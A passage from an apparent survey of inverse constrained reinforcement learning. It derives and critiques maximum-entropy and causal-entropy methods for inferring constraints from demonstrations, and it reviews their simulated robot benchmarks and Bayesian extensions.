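The product form limits which rules the network can represent, because each score depends only on the current state and action. The network can represent "never exceed 100 km/h", but it can represent "never cross the same bridge twice" only if the state records which bridges the agent has already crossed.

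With the score in place of the switch, the probability of a trajectory becomes

P(ξ | θ) = exp(βR(ξ)) ζ(ξ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(βR(ξ)) ζ(ξ) over all trajectories, or an integral if the space is continuous. A switch has no slope, so the greedy algorithm had to try constraints one after another. The score changes smoothly with θ, so the learner can adjust every score at once in whatever direction makes the demonstrations more probable.

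### What the gradient raises and lowers

That direction is the gradient of the log-likelihood. Averaged over N demonstrations, the log-likelihood is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [βR(ξᵢ) + ln ζ(ξᵢ)] − ln Z(θ)

The rewards do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient. The demonstrations contribute the average of ∇ln ζ(ξᵢ), which is easy to compute. The harder part is

∇ln Z(θ) = (1/Z(θ)) Σ exp(βR(ξ)) ∇ζ(ξ)

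where the sum again runs over all trajectories. For any positive function, ∇ζ equals ζ ∇ln ζ. Substituting this gives

∇ln Z(θ) = Σ [exp(βR(ξ)) ζ(ξ) / Z(θ)] ∇ln ζ(ξ)

The expression in square brackets is P(ξ | θ), so the sum is the average of ∇ln ζ over the trajectories that the model itself would generate. The whole gradient is

∇L(θ) = (average of ∇ln ζ(ξ) over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ln ζ(ξ) over the current policy's trajectories)

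The learner no longer has to calculate Z. It only needs a batch of trajectories from a policy that behaves as the model predicts under the current scores.

Following the gradient raises the score of every pair the demonstrators visited and lowers the score of every pair the current policy visits. If both visit a pair equally often, the two effects cancel. A pair's score falls overall when an agent pursuing the known reward visits it more often than the demonstrators did.

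The three-route example shows how this relates to greedy selection. Suppose each route has its own score and all scores start equal. The slope of L with respect to a route's ln ζ is the share of demonstrations that take the route minus the share of the policy's trajectories that take it. This gives −0.665 for x, +0.755 for the middle route and −0.090 for z. For x and z, these are the greedy algorithm's scores with a minus sign. Once ζ(x) has fallen to 0.01 and the other two scores are close to 1, almost no trajectories go through x. The slope for x has then shrunk in magnitude to −0.019, while the slope for z has grown to −0.264. Like the greedy algorithm, the network first deals with the route most conspicuously missing from the demonstrations, and then with the next.

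Learning stops when the average of ∇ln ζ over the policy's trajectories equals its average over the demonstrations. The averages agree when the policy matches the demonstrators' visit frequencies, but with a very small network they can also agree while the policy still behaves differently in ways the network cannot express. In practice, both averages are estimated from a limited number of trajectories, so they do not cancel exactly. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that the updates can conflict where the policy's trajectories overlap with the demonstrations, which slows training and can make safe states look forbidden.

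One advantage of averaging over the switch is that a single demonstration that crosses a forbidden state only weakens the evidence for the constraint instead of ruling it out.

The gradient contains no information about places that neither the demonstrators nor any of the trained policies visited. The greedy algorithm permits these places by default, while a neural network gives them a score extrapolated from the places that were visited. As with the constraints that greedy selection misses, errors in these scores matter mainly when another agent has reason to go there.

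### The forward step

To use the gradient, the learner needs a policy that maximises reward under the current scores. Producing it is the forward step. Anwar and colleagues train a second neural network as the policy, with an objective in which a multiplier λ sets the price of violations:

J(π) + H(π)/β − λ(E[1 − ζ(ξ)] − α)

Here J(π) is the policy's expected total reward, H(π) is its entropy, a measure of how random its behaviour is, and α is the budget for the expected cost. Training updates the policy's parameters to increase this quantity, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. At the same time, it adjusts λ to decrease the quantity. λ rises when the average cost exceeds the budget, which penalises violations more heavily, and falls when the cost is under budget.

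The entropy term connects the trained policy to the maximum-entropy model. Leaving the constraint aside, the KL divergence between a policy and the maximum-entropy distribution is

ln Z − β(J(π) + H(π)/β)

Since a KL divergence is never negative, the policy with the highest sum of reward and weighted entropy is the maximum-entropy distribution itself.

The aim is to find hard constraints, but the forward step solves a soft problem. A sigmoid never reaches 1, so every trajectory has some cost and no policy could meet a budget of zero, so Anwar and colleagues say they use a very small positive budget. With a budget of 0.01, one in a hundred of a policy's trajectories may still pass through a region that the network scores as zero.

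The resulting policy also does not quite match the distribution that the gradient requires. The gradient requires trajectories in proportion to exp(βR) ζ, but the objective above produces them in proportion to exp(βR) exp(−βλ(1 − ζ)). At a score of 0.5, with β = 1 and λ = 10, the second factor should be 0.5 but is 0.007. The policy then almost never visits doubtful trajectories, so nothing pushes their scores the rest of the way to 0. Anwar and colleagues' proof for the constrained case avoids this problem by choosing λ separately for each trajectory, zero if it is within budget and infinite if not, but their algorithm uses a single λ for all trajectories. The mismatch disappears only once nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1 and λ is large.

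Their experimental settings depart further from the theory, with both the budget and the weight of the entropy term listed as 0.0 for every task. A zero budget means that λ can only rise during training. Setting the entropy weight to zero makes β effectively infinite, so the policy is trained to maximize reward instead of to match the maximum-entropy distribution.

This second departure may have helped. In the three-route example, a policy that only maximises reward starts with the route through x, the shortest. Once ζ(x) is low enough, it switches to the middle route. It then matches the demonstrators, so learning stops before it has tried the longer route through z. A maximum-entropy policy would have kept taking the route through z occasionally, and the gradient would have kept lowering ζ(z) whether or not z was forbidden. The demonstrators in the experiments were close to optimal, so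 a policy without an entropy bonus was probably a fair model of them. With human demonstrators, who make mistakes, training with such a policy would forbid any shortcut they had merely overlooked.

Multiplying scores over many steps creates another difficulty. HalfCheetah, one of the simulated robots in the experiments, has episodes of 1,000 steps. If the network scores every step at 0.99, the whole trajectory scores 0.00004, and its cost is almost the maximum of 1, even though each step looks safe. To keep the cost at 0.05, the average step needs a score of about 0.99995. A trajectory with one bad step also has nearly the same cost as one with hundreds, so the policy gains almost nothing by reducing hundreds of bad steps to one. Adding up the costs of individual steps avoids this, and the survey by Liu and colleagues defines the cost of a trajectory as the sum of −ln ζ over its steps. Anwar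 and colleagues list a discount factor for future costs and a network that predicts them among their settings, which suggests that their training also used step-by-step costs despite the product in the formula.

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the method is restricted to deterministic outcomes because the maximum-entropy formula it uses is. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a different form of entropy to remove this restriction.

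### The constraint step

The constraint step updates ζ by comparing the demonstrations with trajectories from the newly trained policy. Followed to the end, the gradient would lead back to forbidding everything that the demonstrators did not do. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a regulariser, a term that rewards the network for high scores:

−δ Σ |1 − ζ(ξ)|

The sum covers both the demonstrations and the policy's trajectories, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. They used 0.5 in two of their tasks and 0.6 in the third.

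How much the regulariser helps depends on how one scales its sum. Suppose the sum is an average over the policy's trajectories, like the policy's part of the gradient. In the three-route example, the likelihood lowers ln ζ(z) at a rate equal to the share of trajectories through z. The regulariser raises it at that rate multiplied by δ and by ζ(z). Both factors are below 1, so the regulariser can slow the fall of ζ(z) but never stop it. With δ = 0.5, it at most halves the speed. In long tasks it has even less effect, because the score of an entire trajectory takes the place of ζ(z) in the multiplication.

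*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on four 7-by-7 grid worlds and reports that the regulariser, which is meant to keep constraint sets small, had limited effect. The learned policy generally matched the expert's well, but in most settings the recovered constraints covered more cells than the true ones. As with greedy selection, a good match with the demonstrations does not guarantee that the constraints are correct.

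Every forward step is a reinforcement-learning run of its own, which makes the loop slow. To save time, Anwar and colleagues make several constraint updates after each forward step. By the second update the scores have changed, and the trajectories come from a policy trained on the old ones. Importance weights correct for this by counting each old trajectory more or less heavily, according to how probable it is under the new scores. The correct weight is

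P_new(ξ) / P_old(ξ) = (ζ_new(ξ) / ζ_old(ξ)) × (Z_old / Z_new)

The rewards cancel, so the weight depends only on the scores. A trajectory whose score has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 counts a quarter as much, apart from the change in Z.

Over long trajectories this weight becomes unstable. If the score of each of 1,000 steps rises by 1%, the weight is about 21,000, and one such trajectory would far outweigh all the others. Anwar and colleagues instead weight each step separately by ζ_new(s, a) / ζ_old(s, a). Their derivation assumes that the steps of a trajectory are independent, which is generally false, and that Z has barely changed. In the three-route example, lowering ζ(x) from 1 to 0.5 reduces Z by a third, so every weight is a third too small and the policy's trajectories lower the scores a third less than they should.

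These approximations are reasonable only while the scores stay close to their old values, so the algorithm stops updating the scores early if they move too far. It estimates the KL divergence in both directions between the policies implied by the old and new scores, and returns to the forward step once either estimate exceeds a limit. The estimates use ω(ξ), the ratio of a trajectory's new score to its old one, and ω̄, the average of this ratio over the sampled trajectories.

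The published upper bound on the divergence of the old policy from the new one is 2 ln ω̄, where ω̄ is the average ratio. This bound is wrong because the derivation inverts the ratio partway through. For example, if half the trajectories have a ratio of 0.5 and half have 1.5, then ω̄ is 1 and the bound is zero, but the true divergence is 0.14. Constraint updates mostly lower the scores of the policy's trajectories, so ω̄ will often be below 1. The bound is then negative and can't trigger early stopping. Early stopping still works because the bound for the opposite direction is correct and has the stricter limit in the experiments, 2.5 instead of 10.

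The whole procedure is as follows.

```
Start with a random feasibility network ζ and a random policy π.
Repeat N times:
    FORWARD STEP
    Train π to earn reward while keeping its cost under ζ within budget.
    Save a copy of ζ as ζ_old.
    CONSTRAINT STEP
    Repeat up to B times:
        Sample a batch of trajectories from π.
        Weight each of their steps by ζ / ζ_old.
        Change ζ to raise ln ζ on the demonstrated steps,
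            lower ln ζ on the weighted steps of π,
            and raise scores generally (the regulariser).
        Estimate both KL divergences.
        If either exceeds its limit, leave the inner loop.
Return ζ and π.
```

In their survey, Liu and colleagues illustrate the alternation with a small map on which an agent looks for the shortest path. In the first round, the agent takes the direct path, the expert does not, and the learner marks the area in between as infeasible. In the second round, the agent finds the next-best shortcut, and the learner marks that as infeasible too. This repeats until the agent follows the expert's path.

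Recent papers still use this loop. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the indicator with a sigmoid network and alternates the same two steps. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) also alternates them, but its constraint step trains a classifier to distinguish the states the policy visits from those the expert visits, and does not use the maximum-entropy likelihood.

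### Tests in simulation

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on three tasks, training the agents in a nominal environment without the constraints. They measured how much reward each agent earned in the true environment, where an episode ends at the first violation, and how many violations per step it committed in the nominal environment.

The first task, LapGridWorld, tests for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by behaving in a way its designers did not intend. The agent moves clockwise or anticlockwise around a rectangular track and earns a reward of 3 whenever it enters a tile marked with a dollar sign. The designers want it to travel clockwise, as the expert does. An agent that only maximises reward steps back and forth over a single dollar tile and earns more than the expert. The learner had one demonstration of 200 steps. Since there are just two actions, it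 needs only to reject anticlockwise moves to prevent the agent from stepping back and forth.

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 18 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions and earns reward for the distance it covers in either direction. Ant, a four-legged robot, has 113 state dimensions and 8 action dimensions and earns reward for moving away from its starting area. Both robots move backwards more easily than forwards, so the experimenters prohibited positions with x < −3. An agent that ignores the constraint runs backwards and soon crosses that boundary, while the experts run forwards. The learner had 10 demonstrations of 1,000 steps for HalfCheetah and 45 of 500 steps for Ant. The feasibility networks were small, with 20 hidden units for HalfCheetah and two layers of 40 for Ant.

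The experimenters compared their method with two baselines. The first is a binary classifier trained in the ordinary way to tell expert trajectories from the agent's, and its output serves as ζ in the forward step. The second adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a discriminator network learns to tell the expert from the agent while the agent learns to behave so that the network can't distinguish them. Here the discriminator is ζ, and the agent maximises R + ln ζ, so a low ζ reduces the agent's reward.

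Their method and the GAIL-style baseline both reached the expert's level, while the binary classifier did much worse. The results are averages over five training runs with different random seeds for LapGridWorld and ten for each robot.

Handling 113 dimensions is an advance over grid-based methods, which would need an impossibly large number of cells. But the constraint involves only one of those dimensions. The tests also do not show how accurately the network located the boundary at −3, because the experts run forwards, away from it. A network that forbade everything behind the starting point would have led to about the same reward.

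Later results are less favourable. Liu, Luo and colleagues retested the three methods on versions of both robots with the same line at −3 but somewhat different rewards. The table gives the average reward each learned policy earned without breaking the constraint and the share of test runs in which it broke the constraint.

| Method | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: runs with a violation | Ant: reward | Ant: runs with a violation |
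|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, after Anwar and colleagues | 3,025 | 40% | 8,546 | 0% |
| GAIL-style | 3,478 | 0% | 7,214 | 0% |
| Binary classifier | 870 | 47% | 11,956 | 0% |

On Ant, the binary classifier, which had failed in the original tests, earned the most reward of the three methods. On HalfCheetah, the maximum-entropy method broke the constraint in two runs out of five, and its reward varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1,365. It also broke the constraint in 88% of runs with a swimming robot, and in 73% of runs on a task where it had to balance a pole on a cart and moving in the forbidden direction earned more reward. On a walking robot, however, it earned the highest reward of the three. Liu, Luo and colleagues conclude that none of the algorithms they tested, including a variational version of their own, is consistently better than the others. It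 is hard to say why the two studies disagree, because the second used different rewards and a separate implementation. At the least, the success of the original experiments depends on details of the set-up, so we can't assume it will carry over to a new task without tuning.

Anwar and colleagues also ran ablations on HalfCheetah, in which they switched off the importance weights, early stopping, or both, and varied the number of constraint updates after each forward step. They concluded from five seeds per setting that both components are important to the method's success. This is plausible for the importance weights, because without them the learner would keep lowering the scores of places the policy would already have stopped visiting. They did not remove the regulariser, so its contribution is unknown.

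### Moving a learned constraint to another robot

An imitation of the expert is useful only to a robot with the same body and goal, but a constraint could also be useful to other robots, just as a speed limit is the same for every vehicle. Anwar and colleagues therefore used the constraints that all three methods had learned from Ant to train two new agents in the forward step, without updating the constraints further.

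One was a Point robot, a simple body that earns reward for moving anticlockwise around a circle of radius 10 units centred on the origin. The forbidden region cuts off about 40% of the circle, so an agent unaware of the constraint would enter the region on every lap. The other was a damaged Ant, with two of its four legs disabled.

Averaged over five seeds, only the agents trained with the maximum-entropy constraint performed as well as an expert. Agents trained with a constraint from either baseline never violated the true constraint, but they earned less reward than agents trained with no constraint, whose episodes ended as soon as they violated it. Anwar and colleagues infer that the constraints from both baselines forbade too many state-action pairs for the new agents to do their tasks.

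The failure of the GAIL-style constraint is more instructive, because on Ant itself it had worked as well as the maximum-entropy constraint. Its training objective may explain the failure. A discriminator estimates how likely a step is to have come from the expert, and once the agent imitates the expert perfectly, the best estimate is 0.5 everywhere. A reward penalty based on this estimate is harmless in fixed-length episodes, because it takes the same amount off every step whatever the agent does. But if the forward step treats 0.5 as a feasibility score, every step is half forbidden, including those the expert took. The binary classifier has the same problem from the start. The maximum-entropy gradient vanishes when the agent matches the expert, whatever the scores are, so it does not push the scores of permitted steps down to 0.5.

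A Point robot has no legs, so it cannot supply most of the 113 numbers that describe an Ant. For the Point experiment, the experimenters therefore reran the Ant experiment with a feasibility network that received only the robot's x and y coordinates. This limited the learner to constraints on position, which gave away a large part of the answer. Someone who did not know what kind of rule the demonstrators were following could not have chosen those inputs with confidence.

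Whether a constraint suits a new body also depends on how agile the two bodies are. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that safe demonstrations look the same whether the demonstrator avoids only the forbidden states or also every state from which it could no longer stop in time. A constraint learned from a less agile robot therefore includes that robot's stopping distance and makes a more agile one too cautious. A robot that can turn away at the last moment adds almost no such margin, so its constraint also suits less agile bodies. An Ant with two disabled legs is presumably less agile than a healthy one, so transferring a constraint from the healthy Ant to the disabled one is the easier direction.

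## Environments where actions have random outcomes

The greedy algorithm and the neural method start from the same formula for the probability of a trajectory, which is exact only when each action's outcome is certain. When a robot can slip or another driver can brake without warning, the demonstrator chooses an action but its outcome is partly random. A trajectory records both, so a model that assigns probabilities to whole trajectories can treat the outcomes as if the demonstrator had chosen them too.

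### Choosing one's luck

Suppose a demonstrator can take a safe action that gives a reward of 2, or a gamble that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is 1. The obvious way to extend the maximum-entropy formula is to multiply each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its chance events. The table shows the result for β = 1.

| Trajectory | Weight | Predicted probability |
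|---|---|---|
| Gamble and win | 0.1 × e¹⁰ = 2,203 | 0.9963 |
| Gamble and lose | 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 | 0.0004 |
| Play safe | e² = 7.4 | 0.0033 |

The model predicts that the demonstrator gambles 99.7% of the time and almost always wins, although the chance of winning is one in ten. A demonstrator who knows only the odds compares an average payoff of 1 for gambling with 2 for not gambling and, with the same β, gambles 26.9% of the time.

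Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the error as a trade of reward for luck. Winning has probability 0.1, whose logarithm is −2.3, so under the model, the demonstrator can guarantee a win by giving up 2.3 of the 10 units of reward, which leaves 7.7. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes this flaw as an agent's assumption that it has some influence over the dynamics.

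This causes constraint inference to treat ordinary prudence as evidence of a constraint. If an expert declines the gamble once, the trajectory model implies that a ban on gambling would make the refusal about 300 times as likely, when the correct factor is 1.4. The error grows with the demonstrator's skill. At β = 0.1, the trajectory model predicts gambling 49.0% of the time, and the correct figure is 47.5%. At β = 3, it predicts gambling almost 100% of the time, and the correct figure is 4.7%.

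### Causal entropy and the soft Bellman recursion

The remedy dates from 2010, when Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended the maximum-entropy principle to situations where information arrives bit by bit. Causal entropy measures only the randomness of the demonstrator's choices, each judged by what the demonstrator knows at the time:

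H(π) = E[−Σₜ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with uncertain results simply because they are uncertain. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the added transition entropy "bonus entropy". In the gamble, it is equivalent to 0.33 units of reward, which would raise the rate of gambling from 26.9% to 33.7% even if the model used the true odds. The rest of the error, which brings the rate to 99.7%, arises because the trajectory formula also lets the odds change.

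The policy that maximises expected reward plus causal entropy follows from a backward calculation. With β folded into the reward and discounting left out, it is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here Q is the value of an action, V is the value of a state, and E is the average over possible next states s′, weighted by their true probabilities. The calculation works backward from the final step. It is called the soft Bellman recursion because it replaces the ordinary Bellman equation's maximum over actions with a smooth function of all the actions' values. In the gamble example, Q is 1 for gambling and 2 for playing safe, so V is ln(e¹ + e²) = 2.31 and the probability of gambling is e^(1 − 2.31), or 0.269.

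The trajectory model differs only in the first line, where it has

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + ln E[exp(V(s′))]

The logarithm of the average of exponentiated values is never below the plain average of those values, and an unlikely outcome with a very high value can make it much larger. If each action has only one possible outcome, the two quantities are equal, so using one instead of the other makes no difference in deterministic environments.

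### Limits on the chance of entering a forbidden state

Randomness also changes what a constraint can mean. If every step carries some chance of slipping into a neighbouring cell, no route past a forbidden cell is perfectly safe, and a strict ban would close the whole neighbourhood. McPherson and colleagues therefore limit the probability of entering a forbidden state x:

P(sₜ₊₁ = x | sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ψ(x)

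A limit of 0 is an outright ban, and a limit of 1 is no constraint. Forbidden actions need no tolerance, because the demonstrator always controls which action to take. Since the limit applies to the choice of action and not its result, a demonstrator who slips into x after a permitted move hasn't violated the constraint. A recorded accident therefore doesn't rule out the constraint, whereas it did in Scobee and Sastry's method.

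The limit applies separately to each step and each forbidden state. In McPherson and colleagues' test grid, a move goes astray 10% of the time, in one of the seven other directions at random, so the agent has a 1.4% chance of landing in each of those neighbouring cells. Suppose someone walks ten steps alongside a wall of forbidden cells, with three of them within reach at every step. The chance of entering any one forbidden cell on a given step stays below a limit of 1.5%, but the chance of slipping into the wall at least once during the walk is about 35%. The limit therefore doesn't describe a demonstrator who cares about the risk of the whole trip.

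McPherson and colleagues set ψ(x) to the highest risk of entering x that any demonstrator accepted in any step, since a lower limit would rule out a demonstration and a higher one can never fit the demonstrations better. This estimate is biased towards caution, because with few demonstrations the riskiest recorded step is probably safer than the riskiest step the demonstrators would accept, but a single reckless step raises the limit for all demonstrators.

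To score a candidate constraint, the algorithm calculates a ratio F for every state, which compares exp(V) with and without the new constraint. F is 1 at the final step, and before that

F(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) exp(E[ln F(s′)])

where the sum covers only the actions that the candidate would still allow, and π is the policy under the constraints chosen so far. The lowest F at the starting state wins. In a deterministic environment, F is simply the share of trajectories that survive the constraint, which is the quantity the greedy algorithm already minimises. For a ban on the gamble, F is 0.731.

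With random outcomes, F takes a geometric average over the possible next states. If one of them has no permitted action, its F is zero, which makes the average zero however unlikely that state is. In a grid where any step can slip, a single dead end could make every route infeasible. The algorithm therefore never sets ψ(x) low enough to rule out every action in a neighbouring state.

Scobee and Sastry need a backward pass to find the policy and then a forward pass to score the candidates. McPherson and colleagues do both in one backward pass, with each candidate's risk limit built into the set of allowed actions. Randomness therefore does not raise the order of computation they report. However, their published algorithm also loops over every time step and action, so the full count is the reported one multiplied by the number of time steps and the number of actions.

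The score has a weakness when data are scarce. The algorithm multiplies the likelihood of every demonstration by 1/F, which is right on average but not for each demonstration. For example, one trip in ten might end up by chance at a junction with two equally good exits, and the candidate constraint might close the left one. F at the start is then 0.5^0.1, or 0.933, so the algorithm counts ten demonstrations as twice as likely under the constraint. That is correct if one of the ten reached the junction and went right. If none reached it, the demonstrations contain no evidence about the left exit, but the algorithm still doubles their likelihood. Gleave and Toyer point out that the same simplification in reward learning requires the frequencies of chance events in the demonstrations to match their true probabilities, which is reasonable only for large datasets.

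In McPherson and colleagues' grid test, the sixth constraint the algorithm inferred was false. They write in the text that the algorithm had recovered the true constraints by the fifth step, but in the results caption they write that it failed to identify the ones outside the demonstrated area.

They also fixed the risk limit at 0.25 for every true and candidate constraint. Away from the edges of the grid, a move aimed at a forbidden cell enters it with probability 0.9, and a move aimed elsewhere enters it with probability at most 0.014, so any limit between those two figures forbids the same moves. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can locate forbidden cells in a grid where moves have random outcomes, but it does not support the paper's further claim that the algorithm learns how much risk an expert tolerates.

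### When the failures are missing from the record

Scobee and Sastry had sketched another treatment of random outcomes in an appendix. They assume that whoever supplies the demonstrations has left out the failures. If an action leads with probability p to a state where no permitted action remains, a proportion p of the times the agent took it will be missing from the data. They set the probability of that outcome to zero and divide the probabilities of the action's other outcomes by 1 − p. They also multiply the policy's probability of each action by the probability that the action avoids such a state, then rescale the results to sum to one.

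Suppose an agent can cross a ledge, with a 20% chance of falling, or take a safe detour, and it chooses each half the time. Out of 100 trips, there are 50 detours, 40 successful crossings and 10 falls. The record contains only the 90 safe trips, so the agent appears to use the ledge 44% of the time and never to fall. If a route crossed ten such ledges in a row, only 11% of attempts would be recorded, and a popular route could look like one that agents avoid.

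Scobee and Sastry stress that the adjusted probabilities describe apparent behaviour and that the physical dynamics stay the same. Their agent need not be cautious, because selecting the data removes the evidence of its accidents. Under McPherson and colleagues' model with a limit of 10%, the agent would avoid the ledge and the record would show 100 detours. Scobee and Sastry's correction is appropriate for hand-picked demonstrations, while the chance limit suits an unedited log of a careful operator.

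### Causal entropy without a table of probabilities

McPherson and colleagues need every transition probability in advance, and their method is too slow for large state spaces. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues remove both limits in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2023 and which the journal *Machine Learning* published in 2025. Their method needs only a simulator. It looks for the policy that maximises

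E[R(ξ)] + H(π)/β

while using each of a set of features about as much as the experts do. The two averages may differ by at most a budget α. The features, written φ(s, a), are non-negative numbers that describe a state-action pair.

Each feature has a multiplier, and λ is the list of these multipliers. Like Anwar and colleagues' method, this one alternates between two steps. It first trains the policy to maximise reward minus a cost λ · φ(s, a), plus the entropy term. Then it raises the multiplier of every feature that the policy uses more than the experts do and lowers the others, though never below zero. The final λ · φ is the learned cost. Because the multipliers cannot be negative, the algorithm can penalise the policy for using a feature too much but cannot reward it for using a feature more. It therefore enforces only the half of the matching condition that concerns constraints.

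If experts who are allowed to gamble do so 26.9% of the time, the causal model already predicts this rate, so the inferred penalty for gambling stays at zero. The trajectory model predicts 99.7%, so a learner using it would need a penalty of 6.7 units to match the experts' rate, and would infer a heavy penalty for something they were allowed to do.

The convergence proof has three parts:

- With the multipliers fixed, repeatedly evaluating and improving the policy leads to the best one, provided the number of actions is finite.
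- The problem of choosing the multipliers is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution.
- Alternating the two works if the policy learns on a faster timescale than the multipliers.

All this requires fixed features and a state space small enough to store in a table. The proof concerns matching the experts' behaviour, so it does not establish that the inferred costs are the true ones. Hard constraints are also a problem. If the experts never use a feature, a policy with any entropy will still use it occasionally, so with a budget of zero the multiplier keeps rising without converging to a finite value.

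For continuous spaces, Baert and colleagues train the policy with PPO and replace the fixed features with a neural network, so the proof no longer covers the method. They first train this network to compress and reconstruct state-action pairs from the experts and from an agent without constraints. Every experiment uses a budget of zero. Baert and colleagues suggest a larger budget for experts who make mistakes, but their published update has the wrong sign for that purpose. With a positive budget α, it would keep raising costs after the policy had matched the experts.

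### Results with and without randomness

The clearest test is a grid world that sometimes ignores the agent's action and moves it to a random neighbouring cell. Each step lowers the reward by 1, and the experimenters raised the probability of a random move from zero to more than 0.4. Averaged over five seeds, Baert and colleagues' method earned slightly less reward and committed slightly more constraint violations as randomness increased. Anwar and colleagues' method and the variational one by Liu, Luo and colleagues did well with little randomness but failed as it increased. This supports Scobee and Sastry's suggestion that the deterministic formula is a fair approximation when chance has little effect on behaviour.

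The comparison also included a later version of Chou and colleagues' method, which treats trajectories that earn more reward than the demonstrations as unsafe. It recovered the constraints every time in the deterministic grid but became unreliable when actions had random outcomes. An unlucky demonstrator earns less than a safe alternative might have, so the method treats that alternative as unsafe. Changing the reward threshold to also sample lower-reward trajectories reduced violations, but it enlarged the search space so much that Baert and colleagues consider the approach impractical for harder tasks with unknown dynamics.

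They then tested their method on the five simulated robots from Liu, Luo and colleagues' benchmark. It did about as well as the other methods on Ant, and earned more reward with fewer violations on HalfCheetah, the walking robot and the pole-balancing task. On the swimming robot it had the fewest violations, but the GAIL-style baseline earned more reward. These robots have deterministic dynamics, where causal and ordinary entropy are equivalent, so the advantage must come from something other than causal entropy, such as the matching objective, the pre-trained features or better tuning.

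The table shows that the results depend heavily on 1/β, the weight of the entropy term. It gives violations as the average share of time steps that broke a constraint.

| Weight of entropy | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah: reward | 3,895 | 4,085 | 3,499 | 2,377 |
| HalfCheetah: violations | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Swimmer: reward | 177 | 257 | 253 | 192 |
| Swimmer: violations | 33% | 0.2% | 12% | 11% |
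| Pole balancing: reward | 27 | 26 | 32 | 29 |
| Pole balancing: violations | 22% | 11% | 12% | 17% |

Ant and the walking robot had no violations at any setting. The main robot experiments used a weight of 0.0001, the setting with the fewest violations. Someone who does not already know the constraint cannot count violations, so they cannot choose the weight this way.

The violation rate can also make a method look safer than it is. The 2023 version of the paper says that evaluation runs stopped at the first violation, and the journal version reports the same numbers. If the runs did stop there, one that fails at step 100 contributes a violation rate of only 1%, and an average of 0.2% could mean that one run in five failed.

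The other random environment is a highway simulator built from recordings of German traffic, where the agent must either keep its distance or stay below a maximum speed. Baert and colleagues' method beat the other three methods by a large margin over ten seeds. They attribute this to traffic being unpredictable, which is plausible, but their method also won on most of the deterministic robots, so causal entropy alone cannot explain the margin. The expert demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true constraints rather than from the recordings. Some scenarios began with a constraint already broken, and even this expert policy could not avoid every violation.

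Baert and colleagues also repeated the transfer experiment from Ant to the Point robot and the damaged Ant. In both reward and violations, their constraint did slightly better than Anwar and colleagues' and much better than the other two methods' constraints. The environments were again deterministic, so the results support the method as a whole but give little evidence of how well it handles random outcomes.

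### Randomness that is still easy to misread

The soft Bellman recursion assumes that the demonstrator and the learner agree on the odds. Suppose the gamble really wins half the time but the demonstrator believes it wins once in a hundred. The learner expects the demonstrator to gamble 95% of the time, but the demonstrator gambles only 13% of the time. The demonstrator has a 0.57 probability of refusing four times in a row, but the learner puts that probability at about five in a million and infers that gambling is banned. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) addresses the corresponding problem in reward learning. It uses tasks with known rewards to estimate what people believe about the dynamics, then uses those beliefs to interpret their behaviour in new tasks. The same approach could work for constraints if the learner already knew the constraints in some tasks. *Inverse Reinforcement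 Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) instead estimates the rewards and dynamics together.

People may also know the odds but dislike the risk. If the gamble paid 30 with probability 0.1, its average payoff would be 3, and the model would expect a demonstrator to take it 73% of the time. Many people would still prefer a guaranteed 2. Ten refusals would have a probability of two in a million under the model, so the method would mistake caution for a rule. McPherson and colleagues propose replacing the average payoff with measures of risk from research on human decisions, but do not test any.

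Rare accidents are a problem for methods that learn from a simulator. If a route causes an accident once in a thousand runs on average, a batch of a thousand runs contains no accident 37% of the time. A policy trained on that batch would not account for the risk. An expert who knew about the risk would avoid the route, and the method would then add a constraint against it, even if the reward already included a penalty for the accident.

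A demonstrator may be able to foresee an outcome that looks random to the learner. Such a demonstrator will take a gamble only when it wins, so the trajectory model's assumption that demonstrators choose their random outcomes is nearly true in this case. For example, a driver may change lanes because of brake lights far ahead that the recorded state leaves out. Human drivers would have this advantage, though Baert and colleagues' simulated experts did not.

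## Probabilities over constraints instead of one best guess

The methods so far each return a single answer, either a list of constraints or a network that scores every state-action pair. A constraint with strong evidence looks the same as one that barely qualified. In the three-route example, where all ten demonstrators took the middle route, maximum likelihood forbids both x, on the shortest route, and z, on the longest, although ten people could easily have avoided the longest route by choice.

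Bayesian methods keep the whole posterior, the probability of every possible constraint set given the demonstrations. To calculate it, the learner needs a prior, the probability of each set before any demonstrations. Suppose x and z are each off limits with prior probability 0.1, independently. Multiplying each set's prior by its likelihood and rescaling the products to sum to one gives the last column.

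| Forbidden places | Prior | Probability that all ten take the middle route | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.0000008 | 0.00004 |
| z | 0.09 | 0.000002 | 0.00001 |
| x | 0.09 | 0.044 | 0.28 |
| x and z | 0.01 | 1 | 0.72 |

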